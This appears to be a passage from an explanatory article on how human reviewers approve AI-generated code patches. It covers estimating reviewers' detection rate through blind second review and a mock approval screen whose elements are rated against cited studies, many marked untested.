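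Rejection and edit rates are easier to collect, but like approval rates, they don't show whether reviewers are careless or the tool is better. Approval times can reveal some rubber-stamping, since nobody can read 300 changed lines in four seconds. But a long time may only mean the page was open, and a shorter time can be a good sign. Reviewers were faster with Hossain and colleagues' linked screen than with the time-ordered one, with no sign of more unsafe approvals.

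A team can estimate what share of bad patches its reviewers catch by having second reviewers check a random sample of both approved and rejected patches. The second reviewers should not know the first decision. Suppose a team approves 900 of 1,000 patches and rejects 100. Second reviewers check 90 of the approved patches and find three bad, which suggests that about 30 bad patches were approved. They check 20 of the rejected patches and find four bad, which suggests that the first reviewers rejected about 20 bad patches and 80 good ones. The estimated detection rate is 20 out of 50 bad patches, or 40%.

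Using the earlier figures, the gate saves 0.8 hours per fix by stopping faults and loses 0.32 hours to rejected good fixes and 0.5 hours to review, so it roughly breaks even. But three bad patches in a sample of 90 is a weak basis for that conclusion. The true number of bad patches that got through could plausibly be between six and 85, which would mean a detection rate of about 19% to 76%, even if the count of 20 stopped patches is exact. Teams therefore need large samples and, because second reviewers also miss faults, planted errors to check those reviewers.

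### A mock approval screen

The screen below applies these results to the empty-basket patch. Nobody has tested the whole combination, and nobody has tested whether any of its elements helps reviewers reject a single bad patch.

| Element | What the reviewer sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question before the patch appears | "What should an empty basket's average price be, and what else uses it?" | Three forcing designs, including answering first, cut over-reliance from 64% to 48% in Buçinca and colleagues' meal task. This question is **untested**. |
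| Original request | "Stop the crash. Customers must still be able to check out." | Both of Hossain and colleagues' better screens quoted the user's restriction. Its separate effect is **untested**. |
| Exact change | The two new lines of code | Adding the exact action came with a fall in unsafe approvals from 55% to 43%. |
| Combined effect | "The average becomes 0. The checkout closes when the average is 0." Links lead to both places in the code. | Linking the facts came with a further fall from 33% to 24%, which could be chance. |
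| Values before and after | Average price: crash, then 0. Checkout: not reached, then closed. | A similar table helped people choose among patches in Wang and colleagues' study. Extending the run to the checkout is **untested**. |
| Tests | "1 test failed on the old code and passes now. 11 tests pass on both." | A test of the first kind raised the share of plausible fixes from 18% to 44% in Cheng and colleagues' data. Xu and Wu found that 46% of passing checks did not test the bug. The effect on reviewers is **untested**. |
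| Gaps in the check | "Not traced: monthly price reports." | **Untested** |
| Confidence score | Hidden until the reviewer records a first decision | Ma and colleagues' trained participants made more errors when the AI's confidence was misleading. Delaying the score is **untested**. |
| Buttons | Approve, Edit and Reject, with the choice and time recorded | Hsu and colleagues propose these records for measuring a gate. The effect of the buttons is **untested**. |

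The statement about the checkout would make the fault hard to miss, but it appears only if the tool has found the connection. If it hasn't, the rest of the screen will look reassuring because it shows a repaired crash and 12 passing tests. The opening question might then be the only thing reminding the programmer what happens when the average price is zero.
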